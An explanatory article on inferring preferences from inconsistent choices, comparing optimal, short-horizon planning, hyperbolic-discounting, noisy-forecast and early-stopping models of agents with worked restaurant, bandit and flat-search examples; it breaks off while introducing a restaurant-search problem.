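# Short-sighted planning and early stopping of information gathering as explanations of inconsistent preferences

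## Inconsistent choices and how utilities are inferred from them

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists often try to infer what people want from what they choose. This method assumes that a person's choices are consistent, but often they are not. Someone may turn down on Tuesday what she picked on Monday, or try for years to quit a habit that she keeps up every day. One possible explanation is that such people have no stable preferences. Another is that their preferences are stable, but they look only a few steps ahead or stop gathering information too soon, and so make choices that seem to reveal shifting values.

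### Utility functions and revealed preference

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person likes better. When the outcomes are certain, only the order of the numbers matters. When they are uncertain, the spacing matters too, because the person has to weigh a small chance of an excellent outcome against a near-certainty of a decent one.

Nobody can observe utilities directly, so economists infer them from choices. *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* (Da Silva and Bonini, 2026) explains this idea, known as revealed preference, through shopping: a consumer who picks one bundle of goods when she could also have afforded another reveals a preference for the first. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice and dropping all reference to mental states. Economists have largely not followed him, according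 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), and the dominant reading today treats a preference as a mental evaluation. On that reading, choices are evidence about preferences and can mislead, whereas if a preference is just a pattern of choice, nobody can choose against her own preferences.

Suppose a diner chooses noodles over pizza, pizza over salad, and salad over noodles. No utility function fits all three choices, because it would have to give noodles a higher number than pizza, pizza a higher number than salad, and salad a higher number than noodles, which would make the number for noodles higher than itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example of a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay 10 cents for each swap she likes. If she starts with A, a dealer can trade her C for A, then B for C, then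 A for B, which leaves her with A again and 30 cents less. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

Someone whose choices form a cycle may still be rational. She may lack knowledge of the options, or the observer may have described them badly. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *a confusion about preference orderings* points out that someone content to go from A to B to C and back to A forever may like that history of the world, and preferences over whole histories need not form a cycle. A diner who wants variety is an everyday example. The three choices therefore rule out a fixed ranking of the three dishes but leave open what should replace it.

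### The optimal-agent model

To infer utilities from choices, an observer needs a model of how utilities produce choices. The usual model assumes an agent who plans well but occasionally makes mistakes. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* (2017), an online textbook by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan, introduces this model with an example in which Tom chooses a restaurant for dinner. Tom values a bad meal at −10, a good one at 6 and a spectacular one at 8. The Italian restaurant serves these with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the French one serves them with probabilities 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. Weighting each utility by its probability gives an expected utility of 3.2 for the Italian restaurant and 5.3 for the French one, so an agent who never made mistakes would always choose the French restaurant.

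Real people choose less reliably. The standard way to allow for this is softmax choice, which makes the probability of an option proportional to *e* raised to the power of α times its expected utility. A higher α means less noise. At α = 0 Tom picks at random, at α = 1 he chooses French about 89% of the time, and as α grows he gets closer to always choosing the option with the highest expected utility. Under this rule, mistakes are rarer when more is at stake, so a softmax hiker may wander off the shortest path when it makes little difference but will hardly ever step off a cliff.

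Most decisions also have consequences for later decisions. The agent therefore adds to the immediate utility of an action the expected utility of everything that follows, up to the horizon, which is the number of decisions that remain in the problem. And the agent may be unsure what the world is like. It then holds beliefs, in the form of probabilities, and revises them by Bayes' rule after each observation, so that a possibility gains weight in proportion to how strongly it predicted what the agent saw. Together these pieces make the optimal-agent model:

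$$P(a) \propto e^{\alpha\,EU_b[a]}, \qquad EU_b[a] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(s,a) + EU_{b'}[a']\,\big]$$

*b* is the agent's current beliefs, *s* is the state of the world, and *U*(*s*, *a*) is the immediate utility of action *a*. *b*′ is the agent's beliefs after the next observation, and *a*′ is the next action, which the agent expects to choose by the same rule. The average is over everything the agent cannot predict. When no decisions remain, there is no second term.

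### Bandit problems and the value of information

An uncertain agent has a reason to act that an all-knowing agent lacks, which is to learn something. In a restaurant problem from the textbook, a diner knows that restaurant A is worth 3 to her and thinks restaurant D is equally likely to be worth 0 or 5. If she has to choose without learning more, A is better because D's expected value is only 2.5. If she can look through D's window first, she will eat at D when it turns out to be good and at A otherwise, for an average of 4. The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after an observation instead of before it, here 4 − 3 = 1. A detour to the window is worth making if it reduces her utility by less than 1.

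If the window is boarded up, she can judge D only by eating there, and the case becomes a bandit problem, a repeated choice among options, called arms, whose payoffs the chooser learns only by trying them. Powell's *On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs* (2020) describes these as problems in which decisions affect what we observe and learn. In the simple version that MIT's *L23 Bandits* (2025) presents, pulling an arm changes the agent's beliefs about that arm alone.

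With one dinner left, the diner should eat at A. With two left, she should try D, because doing so lowers her expected utility tonight by 0.5 but raises it tomorrow by 1. With ten left, trying D first and then sticking with the better place has an expected utility of 38.5, against 30 for ten dinners at A. Her utilities are the same in all three cases, and only the number of dinners at which she can use what she learns differs.

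### Running the model backwards

So far, the model predicts choices from utilities. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) calls this a forward model and contrasts it with an inverse model, which infers beliefs, goals and desires from actions. The observer inverts the model with the same rule that the agent uses to learn about restaurants. She lists the utility functions that the person might have, gives each a starting probability, and works out how likely the observed choice would be under each one. She then raises the probability of the functions that made the choice more likely and lowers the probability of the rest.

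An observer starts with three equally probable hypotheses about a stranger at a food court: he values noodles 2 points above pizza, he values pizza 2 points above noodles, or he is indifferent. The observer fixes α at 1 to set the scale, since doubling every utility and halving α would leave the choices unchanged. The stranger orders noodles. The first hypothesis gave that choice a probability of 0.88, the second 0.12 and the third 0.5, so the observer's confidence that he prefers noodles rises from 33% to 59%. The next day he orders pizza. Indifference is now the most probable hypothesis, at 54%, and the two strong preferences split the remainder equally. The observer interprets the inconsistent choices as weak preference plus noise because her hypotheses allow no other explanation.

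Some choices reveal much more about preferences than others. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, showed people 47 choices among bags of candy and asked them to rank how strongly each one suggested a liking for candy X. Participants ranked a choice of a single X over four other single candies highest. They considered a choice of X plus three other candies over one lone candy weak evidence, since nearly anybody would take four candies over one. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, under which a choice that every hypothesis predicts does not help distinguish between them. The model's predictions agreed with participants' rankings, and a later experiment by Jern and colleagues found that people do not expect others to be perfect maximisers. People seem to allow for some noise in others' choices, much as softmax does.

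### Random and systematic error

Noise is a poor description of many human failings, though. The textbook gives the example of Fred, who smokes every day. He has tried to quit several times and still wants to. He knows the health effects and, from experience, what the cravings are like.

The optimal-agent model can attribute Fred's smoking to false beliefs, unusual preferences or noise, but each explanation has problems. Fred is well informed, so false beliefs do not explain his behavior. Nor can a craving briefly convince him that smoking is worth it, because beliefs in this model change only in response to observations, and a craving changes what Fred wants without giving him any information about the world. If he simply likes smoking more than he minds the harm, it is hard to see why he buys patches and throws his cigarettes away. Noise does not fit the pattern of his lapses, which come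 daily and can be forecast by anyone who knows him. A value of α low enough to produce them would also make his other choices erratic, and people who smoke against their own wishes do not generally choose at random in everything else.

Errors like Fred's are systematic, meaning that they go in a predictable direction. Another example is the student who always plans to start early but always finishes just before the deadline. An observer who treats such errors as noise may still predict behaviour well but infer the wrong values, for instance by correctly predicting that Fred will smoke tomorrow but wrongly concluding that he wants to. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) illustrates this danger with another smoker.

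The textbook sorts systematic errors into biases and bounds. Biases are errors on problems that a simple computer program could solve easily. Bounds are limits of time and memory that any agent runs into once a problem is large enough. Even bandit problems get large quickly. Three restaurants and ten dinners allow 59,049 sequences of choices, without counting what the diner might learn along the way. The textbook does not present the distinction as firmly established by science, and many researchers think that biases are themselves shortcuts for coping with bounds.

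### Rival explanations of one inconsistent record

In the diner example, suppose the observer knows that the diner values a good meal at D at 5, a bad meal there at 0, and a meal at a third restaurant, B, at 4. For ten nights the diner can go to A or D, and she eats at A every time. On another evening, with only one dinner to choose, she picks B over A. An optimal agent who thought D equally likely to be good or bad would avoid it for all ten nights only if A were worth more than about 4.5. But choosing B over A implies that A is worth less than 4. No single value for A explains both choices, at least if the diner is an optimal agent with accurate beliefs and little noise in her choices.

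Changing tastes would resolve the conflict, since she may have gone off A in between. But if utilities can change freely after every choice, they can fit any record of choices and can't be used to predict the next one. The explanation is more constrained if utilities change only for a stated reason, such as a taste for variety that makes a dish less appealing with each repetition. That version works badly here, because a diner who craved variety is unlikely to have spent ten nights at A.

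False beliefs are also consistent with the diner's choices. If she wrongly gives D only a one-in-ten chance of being good, trying it lowers her expected utility by 2.5 on the first night and raises it by a total of 1.8 over the other nine. Staying at A and choosing B over A are then both optimal for someone who values A at 3.

Noise is a much worse explanation. She would have to make a mistake in the same direction ten times in a row, and even a person who chose by tossing a coin would do that only once in 1,024 attempts.

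Under hyperbolic discounting, a person multiplies the utility of an outcome at delay *d* by 1/(1 + *kd*), where a larger *k* means more impatience. This factor drops steeply at first and then flattens. With *k* = 1 per day, she prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only 55 in today's terms. If both payments are delayed by another 30 days, she prefers the $110, which is now worth about 3.4, compared with 3.2 for the $100. When the thirtieth day arrives, she switches to the $100. An exponential discounter, however impatient, never reverses in this way, because she reduces value by the same proportion for each day of delay, which keeps the ratio between the two payments constant.

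A hyperbolic discounter's choices depend on whether she foresees that her preferences will reverse. A naive agent assumes that her future selves will weigh options as she does now, while a sophisticated agent predicts their choices correctly. Evans and colleagues illustrate this with two walkers who prefer a vegetarian café to a donut shop. Naive Alice takes the shortest path to the café, which leads past the donut shop, and gives in to temptation when she reaches the shop. Sophisticated Beth takes a longer route to avoid the temptation. When the researchers asked 120 people to rate explanations of these routes, temptation (yielding to it or avoiding it) scored highest, ahead of a wish for variety and a simple preference for donuts or a long walk.

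The same distinction matters for the diner. Suppose her *k* is a steep 3 per night and A is worth 3. If she is naive, she judges every night that it would be better to try D later, so she never goes, which fits the observer's record. If she is sophisticated, she foresees the postponing and, in the model, tries D on the third night, which contradicts the record.

Short-sighted planning is a simpler explanation of the same ten nights. A reward-myopic agent chooses as if the problem ended after a few steps. A diner who plans one dinner at a time compares 3 with 2.5 each evening and goes to A. She also chooses B over A when she can. One stable set of utilities accounts for all these choices without assuming that she is impatient or pessimistic.

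Early stopping means ending a search when the expected benefit of continuing still exceeds the expected loss. The clearest example is a variant with two unknown restaurants, each equally likely to be worth 0 or 5. She tries one, gets a 0, and goes to A for the remaining nine nights. If she had tried the other, she would have lost 0.5 on average that night and gained 8 on average over the later nights. One formal version of the idea is the update-myopic agent, who counts all future rewards but assumes that she will learn nothing after a fixed number of steps.

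False beliefs, naive discounting and short planning can therefore all explain the original record, and observing ten more nights at A would not distinguish between them. Telling the diner, credibly, that D is as likely to be good as bad and then observing where she eats might. She should try D that evening if mistaken pessimism was keeping her away, but she will go back to A if she plans one dinner at a time.

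## Models of agents that plan only a few steps ahead

The diner who plans one dinner at a time is the simplest case of a reward-myopic agent. At each step, such an agent takes the action that would be best if the problem ended after C_g steps, counting the current one. The planning bound C_g is a whole number, usually much smaller than the horizon. Someone with C_g = 5 who faces 1,000 decisions chooses her first action by considering only steps 1 to 5, her second by considering only steps 2 to 6, and so on.

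### The planning bound

The textbook leaves the formula for this agent as an exercise. One way to write it is to add a counter *d* to the optimal-agent model, which records how many steps ahead the agent is imagining:

$$EU_b[a,d] = \begin{cases} \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(s,a) + EU_{b'}[a',d+1]\,\big] & \text{if } d < C_g - 1 \\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(s,a)\,\big] & \text{if } d = C_g - 1 \end{cases}$$

The action she is about to take has *d* = 0, and the one after it has *d* = 1. The calculation stops at *d* = C_g − 1, as though nothing followed, or earlier if the problem ends first. She acts, observes the result, revises her beliefs, sets *d* back to 0 and calculates again. If C_g is at least as large as the horizon, she is the optimal agent.

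Resetting the counter makes the agent mispredict her own future choices. With C_g = 5, her plan for tomorrow takes account of only four steps, because it stops where today's calculation stops. When tomorrow comes, she will look five steps ahead and may abandon the plan, even though she has learned nothing and her utilities have not changed.

### What short planning saves and costs

With three restaurants and ten dinners, a diner with C_g = 2 compares nine sequences of choices on each of the first nine evenings and three on the last, for a total of 84. Planning all ten dinners at once would mean comparing 59,049 sequences.

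Planning only a few steps ahead saves less computation if the agent already knows everything relevant about the world. A program can then store the value of each situation and reuse it, so the work grows only moderately with the horizon. Storing values helps much less when the agent is still learning, because each run of good and bad meals may leave the diner with different beliefs. An optimal agent needs a plan for all of them, whereas a reward-myopic agent considers only the beliefs she has now or might have soon. Ilut and Valchev (2024) point out in *Learning Optimal Behavior Through Reasoning and Experiences* that dynamic problems are often too hard for highly trained economists to solve in full, yet standard economic models assume that the people in them know the solution.

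Short planning works well when a series of good short-term choices adds up to a good long-term result. It works badly for tasks like climbing a mountain, where the climb gets more exhausting until the summit. A hiker with a low C_g turns back or never sets off. One remedy is to give the agent artificial rewards along the way that stand in for the distant benefit, such as a point for every hundred metres of height.

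Agents that plan only a few steps ahead do better on bandit problems, because they can reach a good arm without a long sequence of preparations. According to the textbook, even an agent with C_g = 1 does well on them, provided that her choices are noisy. In its example, one arm gives a reward of 1.5 with probability 0.25, the other gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and the agent starts out unsure of both probabilities. With C_g = 1 and α = 10, her average reward over 100 pulls is close to 0.5, the average she could expect if she had known the better arm from the start.

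Noise can help a myopic agent because it makes her try things she would never try on purpose. The diner from the previous section, for whom A is worth 3 and D either 0 or 5, stays at A for all ten nights if she has C_g = 1 and makes no errors, for a total of 30. With α = 1, she tries D on 38% of evenings until she knows what it is like, and then usually chooses the better of the two. Her expected total rises to about 35.5, against 38.5 for an optimal agent, who would never gain from making more mistakes in this problem. With α = 10, she tries D on fewer than 1% of evenings and the benefit almost disappears.

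### A project refused and then finished

Suppose a project costs 1 at the first step and 1 at the second, and pays 5 at the third. An agent with C_g = 2 can take it on or decline and get nothing. She counts only the two costs, which total −2, and declines. In another episode, somebody else has already paid the first cost, and she can either take a sure 3 now or pay 1 and finish the project. The reward is now within her bound, so she values finishing at −1 + 5 = 4 and turns down the 3.

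An observer who assumes optimal planning and tries to infer the value of the reward, *R*, reaches a contradiction. Declining at the start implies −1 − 1 + *R* < 0, so *R* is below 2. Finishing instead of taking 3 implies −1 + *R* > 3, so *R* is above 4. Random error does not explain both choices well. If the observer treats each episode as a single softmax choice with α = 1, the probability of seeing both choices is at most about 7%, at *R* = 3.

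Once the observer allows for a planning bound, the contradiction disappears, and she can also infer the bound. An agent with C_g = 1 would have taken the 3, since finishing would have looked like a loss of 1. An agent with C_g = 3 or more would have accepted the project at the start. The choices therefore fit only C_g = 2 and a reward above 4. The refusal then gives no information about the reward, because the agent would have refused however large the reward was.

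The same agent makes the opposite mistake when costs come late. A subscription might give her a bonus of 2 when she signs up, nothing one step later, and a bill for 5 the step after that. She signs up because the bill is beyond her planning bound. One step later the bill is within the bound, and she would pay up to 5 to cancel. To an observer who assumes she plans optimally, she seems to have wanted the subscription and then stopped wanting it.

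### When trying the unknown is worthwhile

Short planning also reduces exploration, by an amount that can be calculated exactly in a simple bandit problem. The textbook uses one with two arms. The first always gives chocolate, which is worth *c* to the agent. The second gives either champagne every time or nothing every time. Champagne is worth 20, and the agent assigns a probability of 0.3 to the second arm giving it.

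Suppose *T* pulls remain. If the agent never tries the second arm, she gets *cT*. If she tries it now, one pull tells her everything. With probability 0.3 she gets champagne for all *T* pulls, and with probability 0.7 she gets nothing once and chocolate for the other *T* − 1. She should try it if

$$0.3 \cdot 20\,T + 0.7\,c\,(T-1) > cT, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad c < \frac{60\,T}{3T+7}$$

If champagne is worth more than chocolate, trying it later is never better than trying it now, because waiting only shortens the time she has left to enjoy it.

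A reward-myopic agent does the same calculation but replaces *T* with the smaller of C_g and *T*. The table gives the value of chocolate below which each agent tries the second arm.

| Pulls left | Optimal agent | C_g = 1 | C_g = 2 | C_g = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 6 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 16.2 | 6 | 9.2 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 19.5 | 6 | 9.2 | 12.6 |

More time makes exploration more attractive to an optimal agent, and with enough time she will try the second arm even if chocolate is nearly as good as champagne. For a reward-myopic agent, time beyond the bound makes no difference. For example, an agent with C_g = 2 who values chocolate at 12 and has 100 pulls left considers only the next two. Over those two pulls, chocolate is worth 24 and trying the other arm is worth 20.4, so she chooses chocolate. The calculation is the same at the next pull, so she keeps choosing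 chocolate and ends up with 1,200, when trying the second arm at the start would have given her about 1,432 on average. An observer who assumed that she was planning optimally over all 100 pulls would conclude that she valued chocolate at more than 19.5.

In the diner's problem, a slightly higher utility and a slightly longer bound can also produce the same choices. When she plans over *n* dinners, she should try D if A is worth less than 5*n*/(*n* + 1), which is 2.5 for one dinner and 3.3 for two. If A is worth 3, she would have tried D on the first night if she had looked two dinners ahead, so her ten nights at A fit only C_g = 1. If A is worth 3.5, they fit both C_g = 1 and C_g = 2.

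### Short planning compared with hyperbolic discounting

Like the hyperbolic discounters of the previous section, who multiply the utility of an outcome at delay *d* by 1/(1 + *kd*), reward-myopic agents give most weight to the near future and revise their plans as they go. Reward-myopic agents and naive discounters also both mispredict their own later choices. According to the textbook, reward-myopic agents and discounters differ greatly in computation, because short planning is easy to make fast, while a discounter still has to work through the whole future before discounting its value.

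Both kinds of agent also explore less than a patient, farsighted agent would. In one of the textbook's examples, a skier decides each year for ten years where to go on holiday. Tahoe is worth 1 to her, and Chile is worth 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. Trying Chile instead of Tahoe lowers her expected utility in the first year by 0.5. If Chile is good, she gains 4 in each of the other nine years, so the expected gain is 3.6. But if she halves the value of an outcome for every year of delay, that gain shrinks to just under 0.4, and she stays with Tahoe. A failure to explore is therefore weak evidence of myopia, since impatience has the same effect.

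Preference reversals are more informative because the two models predict different ones. In the earlier choice between $100 on one day and $110 the day after, a hyperbolic discounter with *k* = 1 per day switches to the $100 once the first payment is less than nine days away. A reward-myopic agent with a bound of seven daily steps is indifferent when both payments are a month away, because she counts neither. She prefers the $100 when only the first payment falls within the bound, and the $110 from the time both do. She therefore becomes more patient as the payments approach, whereas the discounter becomes less patient. According to the textbook, most people in experiments with questions of this kind prefer the $110 when both payments are distant, and a significant proportion switch to the $100 when it becomes available immediately. A sharp planning bound explains this pattern poorly. Even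 a bound of C_g = 1, which makes an agent take the $100 today, gives her no reason to prefer the $110 a month earlier.

The project works in the other direction, since hyperbolic discounting cannot explain the pair of choices there. Let *D*₁ and *D*₂ be the factors by which a discounter multiplies the utility of outcomes one and two steps away. Refusing the project at the start requires *D*₂*R* < 1 + *D*₁, and finishing it instead of taking 3 requires *D*₁*R* > 4. Combining the two gives

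$$\frac{D_2}{D_1} < \frac{1+D_1}{4} \le \frac{1}{2}$$

The second step of delay would thus have to cut the value of the reward by more than half. Under hyperbolic discounting, the ratio of the value after two steps to the value after one is (1 + *k*)/(1 + 2*k*), which is above one half for every *k* because the curve flattens after its first drop. So no hyperbolic discounter makes both choices, however much she values the reward. An exponential discounter could, but only if she cut values by more than two thirds at every step and valued the reward at more than 12.

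The agents also differ in their demand for commitment, meaning their willingness to pay to restrict their own later options. A sophisticated hyperbolic discounter will pay to avoid temptation. A reward-myopic agent and a naive discounter won't, because both assume they will carry out their current plans. Paying for commitment is therefore evidence against short planning as the full explanation, but not paying does little to distinguish short planning from naive discounting.

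Experience with a task might help distinguish discounting from a planning bound. The discount rate *k* is part of a person's preferences, which practice gives her no reason to change. A planning bound reflects what she can work out, and people get better at working things out. However, the basic model treats the bound C_g as fixed, so it predicts no effect of practice unless we add the assumption that the bound grows with it.

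### How noisy forecasts make a patient agent look impatient

A fixed bound is also crude because a person who plans five steps ahead presumably has some idea of what lies at step six. In some economic models, the agent instead chooses how far to look by comparing the mental effort of another step with its likely benefit. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) drops the cutoff and assumes that forecasts become gradually less reliable with distance. The agent is perfectly patient and gives a pleasure next year the same weight as a pleasure today, but she doesn't know how large next year's pleasure will be.

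When she imagines an event *t* days away whose true utility is *u*, she gets a signal *s*, equal to *u* plus random noise with mean zero and variance σ²(*t*). She also has a prior belief about events of this type, with mean μ and variance σ²ᵤ. Both the noise and the prior follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. Bayes' rule then tells her to take a weighted average of the signal and the prior mean, with each weight proportional to one over the variance. The weight on the signal is

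$$D(t) = \frac{1/\sigma^2(t)}{1/\sigma^2(t) + 1/\sigma_u^2} = \frac{1}{1 + \sigma^2(t)/\sigma_u^2}$$

and her estimate is μ + *D*(*t*)(*s* − μ). Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls an unreliable signal towards what is normal for that kind of event. The noise averages out across many such agents, so the average estimate is μ + *D*(*t*)(*u* − μ). If the prior mean is zero, this is just *D*(*t*) times *u*, the true utility multiplied by a factor that falls with delay.

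The last step is to assume that the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay, so that σ²(*t*) = σ²*t*, where σ² is the variance added by each day. Then

$$D(t) = \frac{1}{1 + kt}, \qquad k = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_u^2}$$

This is the hyperbolic discount function, but *k* now measures how unreliable the agent's forecasts are compared with how much such events really vary. Gabaix and Laibson call it as-if discounting. The exact hyperbola depends on the noise growing in proportion to delay, but the as-if discount rate falls with delay whenever the variance grows at a steady or slowing pace. Discounting would be exponential only if the variance grew exponentially, which Gabaix and Laibson regard as a heroic assumption.

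Their example of a driver and a pothole shows the mechanism in a case where impatience is an unlikely explanation. Hitting a pothole lowers the driver's utility by 1 on average, with a variance of 1 across potholes. Her impression of a pothole from a distance has a noise variance of 9, so she gives it a weight of 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. Hitting the pothole ahead would lower her utility by 4, and steering around it would lower it by 2. Her estimate of the loss from hitting it is, on average, 1 + 0.1 × (4 − 1) = 1.3. With that estimate, which is below 2, she stays on course and hits the pothole. An observer who knew its size might think she cared little about a jolt a few seconds away, but she made the best decision she could with what she knew.

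The reward-myopic agent is an extreme case of the same model. If the prior mean is zero and the noise is zero for every step inside the bound and infinite beyond it, then *D* is 1 up to the bound and 0 afterwards, which is the rule that C_g imposes. The two models differ in how the noise grows, which affects the choices they can explain. With proportional noise, the average agent has the same hyperbolic discount curve as the discounter, so she shows the usual reversal between $100 and $110 but not the reversal over the project.

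The model's predictions also depend on the assumption that the prior mean is zero. Gabaix and Laibson defend it by arguing that good and bad events are both common and that even a pleasant event usually takes the place of something else. When they set the mean to 1 and *k* to 0.1, an event worth 0.5 looks better the further away it is, because its perceived value rises towards the mean. An event worth −1 seems neutral ten periods ahead and mildly pleasant beyond that. Ordinary discounting produces neither effect because it moves values only towards zero. Finding these effects would be good evidence for the model, but a researcher would first need an independent measure of what people expect from events of that type.

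### What the forecasting model predicts

The agent in this model reverses her preferences without weakness of will. While two rewards are both far off, she tends to prefer the larger, later one. When the smaller one arrives, she knows exactly how good it is, while her estimate of the larger one is still shrunken, so she tends to take the smaller one. She has no reason to prevent this by committing herself in advance. Gabaix and Laibson think this may explain why markets sell so little commitment for its own sake, with personal trainers and website blockers as the familiar exceptions. Economists have elicited demand for commitment in experiments, but most found it weak, with little or no willingness to pay.

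Anything that makes forecasts more accurate should make people look more patient. The model predicts less as-if discounting among people who are more intelligent, know the type of decision better, have more time to think or face higher stakes, and more among people under mental load. Because forecasting skill varies from one subject to another, someone can look impatient about money but not about health.

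Gabaix and Laibson cite findings consistent with each of these predictions. Measured discount rates are lower among people with higher IQ scores, and they correlate only weakly across different types of decision. In an abstract computer task, monkeys behaved as if a reward lost 10% of its value with every second of delay, but they showed very little discounting in a foraging task with the same timing on the same kind of screen. A monkey's basic attitude to time seems unlikely to differ so much between the two tasks, so the monkeys probably understood one of them better.

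The other findings are weaker evidence. Intelligent people differ from others in many ways besides forecasting, and mental load might weaken self-control instead of foresight. Much of this evidence is also older than the model, so agreement with it was not a risky prediction. The effect of stakes is a better test because Samuel Gershman and Rahul Bhui found it while developing an idea from an early version of the paper.

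### Can choices separate limited foresight from impatience?

One objection is that if noisy forecasts and hyperbolic discounting lead to the same choices, it may be impossible to tell which is at work. Gabaix and Laibson accept much of this objection and prove a version of it. They imagine a social scientist who observes their patient agent, wrongly believes that she discounts the future, and fits a standard statistical model of noisy choice to her decisions. Even with perfect data on how often she takes the earlier reward, he estimates a discount function identical to *D*(*t*), scaled so that it starts at 1, and he cannot detect his mistake from the data. Gabaix and Laibson conclude that naive hyperbolic discounting and myopia with proportionally growing noise are observationally equivalent.

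The mistake would matter because the two explanations imply different things about what the agent wants. If the discounting is a preference, a person who neglects her retirement is giving her later years the weight she thinks they deserve. If it comes from poor foresight, she cares about those years as much as she cares about this one, and the scientist has badly underestimated how much they matter to her. In that case, helping her picture the future also gets her more of what she already wants.

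They reply that a single set of choices cannot distinguish the explanations, but changes in a person's choices as she learns can. As she gains experience, her forecasts improve and her as-if discounting should shrink, whereas a true taste for early rewards should not change. If that taste is hyperbolic, she should also learn from experience that she gives in to temptation, and begin to want commitment. Their example is a 50-year-old who finally realises that he has to delete the chess app from his iPad. Someone whose only problem was poor foresight would not need to delete the app, because she would play less chess as she came to see what she was giving up.

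They apply the same reasoning to a third explanation, that people prefer early rewards because they doubt that late ones will arrive. Here a researcher can simply ask people how likely they think they are to get the money. Experience can reduce or increase this doubt, since a lender may find a customer more or less reliable than he expected.

The reply works in principle, but the effects of learning are also hard to interpret. Gabaix and Laibson cite a study in which researchers taught older workers how much their Social Security payments would rise if they retired later, and labour supply rose by four percentage points over the following year. Poor foresight could explain this, but so could heavy discounting combined with mistaken beliefs about the rules, because a worker who discounts the future heavily may also decide to wait once she learns that waiting pays more than she thought.

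A cleaner test would give people more time to think but no new facts. Alex Imas, Michael Kuhn and Vera Mironova came close by asking people to divide a tedious task between the present and a later date. Some decided at once, and others had an hour to think first. Those given the hour chose more patiently, and among them, people who were better at processing information were more patient than the rest. A fixed taste for putting off work would explain neither result. But an hour may also be long enough for an impulse to fade, so the experiment is clearer evidence against a constant *k* than for better forecasts.

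## Models of agents that stop gathering information early

A person who considers the whole future can still choose badly if she settles on an option before she knows enough about the others. Whether she stopped too soon depends on how much time, effort or money further search would have taken, so models of early stopping need a rule for when a search should end.

### When a search should end

A rational agent keeps searching as long as the best plan for further search has an expected gain greater than its expected cost. Suppose a woman is looking for a flat. Any flat is worth between 0 and 10 to her, with every value in that range equally likely. Each viewing costs her *c*, and she can go back to any flat she has seen. If the best flat so far is worth *x*, the next one beats it with probability (10 − *x*)/10, and by (10 − *x*)/2 on average when it does. The expected gain from one more viewing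 is therefore (10 − *x*)²/20, and she should stop once this is no more than *c*, that is, once

$$x \ge 10 - \sqrt{20c}$$

If a viewing costs 0.2, she should take the first flat worth 8 or more, which she will find after five viewings on average. If a viewing costs 0.8, she should take the first worth 6 or more, which takes two and a half. Settling for 6 is stopping too early only if a viewing costs less than 0.8. At a cost of 0.2, it leaves her with an average of 7.5 after costs, compared with 8 if she waits for a flat worth at least 8.

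An observer who sees only which flats she views and which one she takes can't tell early stopping from costly search. Pessimism could also explain her choice, since she would settle for 6 if viewings cost 0.2 and she believed no flat was worth more than about 7.8. The observer has to learn her costs and beliefs from another source before concluding that she stopped too early.

In this problem the searcher can ignore every viewing after the next one and still stop at the right time. The best flat so far can only be replaced by a better one, so if another viewing isn't worth its cost now, it never will be. Many searches lack this property, and in those an agent who looks only one observation ahead can stop too early.

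### Satisficing

Herbert Simon argued in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that people lack the information and computing power to find the best option, and he described a simpler way to choose, which he soon named satisficing. The chooser has an aspiration level, a value she considers good enough. She examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it. Her aspiration level rises if good options are easy to find and falls if they are hard to find.

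A satisficing flat hunter with an aspiration level of 8 behaves exactly like an optimal searcher for whom viewings cost 0.2. But if viewings suddenly become cheaper, the optimal searcher raises her standard at once, while the satisficer keeps hers at 8 until experience leads her to change it. Satisficing therefore leads to early stopping only when the aspiration level is too low for the current cost of viewings.

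Satisficing can also make stable preferences look unstable. A satisficer with an aspiration level of 6, choosing between two flats worth 7 and 9, takes whichever she sees first. An observer who doesn't know the order may record that she preferred the flat worth 7 in March and the one worth 9 in June. But an optimal searcher with viewing costs of 0.8 would also take the first flat she sees. Choices that depend on order are therefore evidence that someone searches one option at a time, but little evidence about whether she searches long enough.

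### The update-myopic agent

Satisficing does not explain why someone would set her standard too low. The update-myopic agent wrongly assumes that she will learn nothing beyond a bound of C_m steps, so she imagines making any later choice with the beliefs she has at the bound.

The textbook by Evans and colleagues builds her by changing one part of the optimal-agent model. With *d* counting imagined steps as in the formula for short planning, her imagined belief after action *a* and observation *o* is

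$$b'(s') \propto I(s',a,o,d)\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s), \qquad I = \begin{cases} O(s',a,o) & \text{if } d < C_m \\ 1 & \text{if } d \ge C_m \end{cases}$$

*T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the probability that the action leads from state *s* to state *s*′, so the sum gives her belief about where the action has taken her. *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) is the probability of observing *o* in *s*′, and multiplying by it is ordinary Bayesian learning. From the bound onwards the multiplier is 1, so the observation doesn't change her belief. She still expects to know which street she will be in, because that follows from her own steps, but she doesn't expect to learn anything by looking around.

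She in fact never stops learning, and she replans after each step, as the reward-myopic agent does. If C_m is infinite, she is the optimal agent.

Her mistake is harmless in the choice between chocolate and champagne from the previous section, because a single pull of the uncertain arm removes all the uncertainty. Even with C_m = 1, she tries that arm whenever an optimal agent would.

She also does not behave like the diner who gave up on unknown restaurants after one bad meal. An update-myopic diner with C_m = 1 would have tried the second unknown restaurant, so the diner who gave up stopped early for some other reason, such as a low aspiration level.

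### Restaurant Search

The mistake matters when an agent has to act before she can learn. In a simplified version of the textbook's Restaurant Search problem, a visitor to a foreign city stands at a crossroads. Restaurant A, which she knows is worth 3, is two steps west. Restaurants D and E stand side by side three steps east. She knows that one is worth 5 and the other 0, but she has to walk up to them and see which is busy to find out which is better. Each step reduces her payoff by 0.1.

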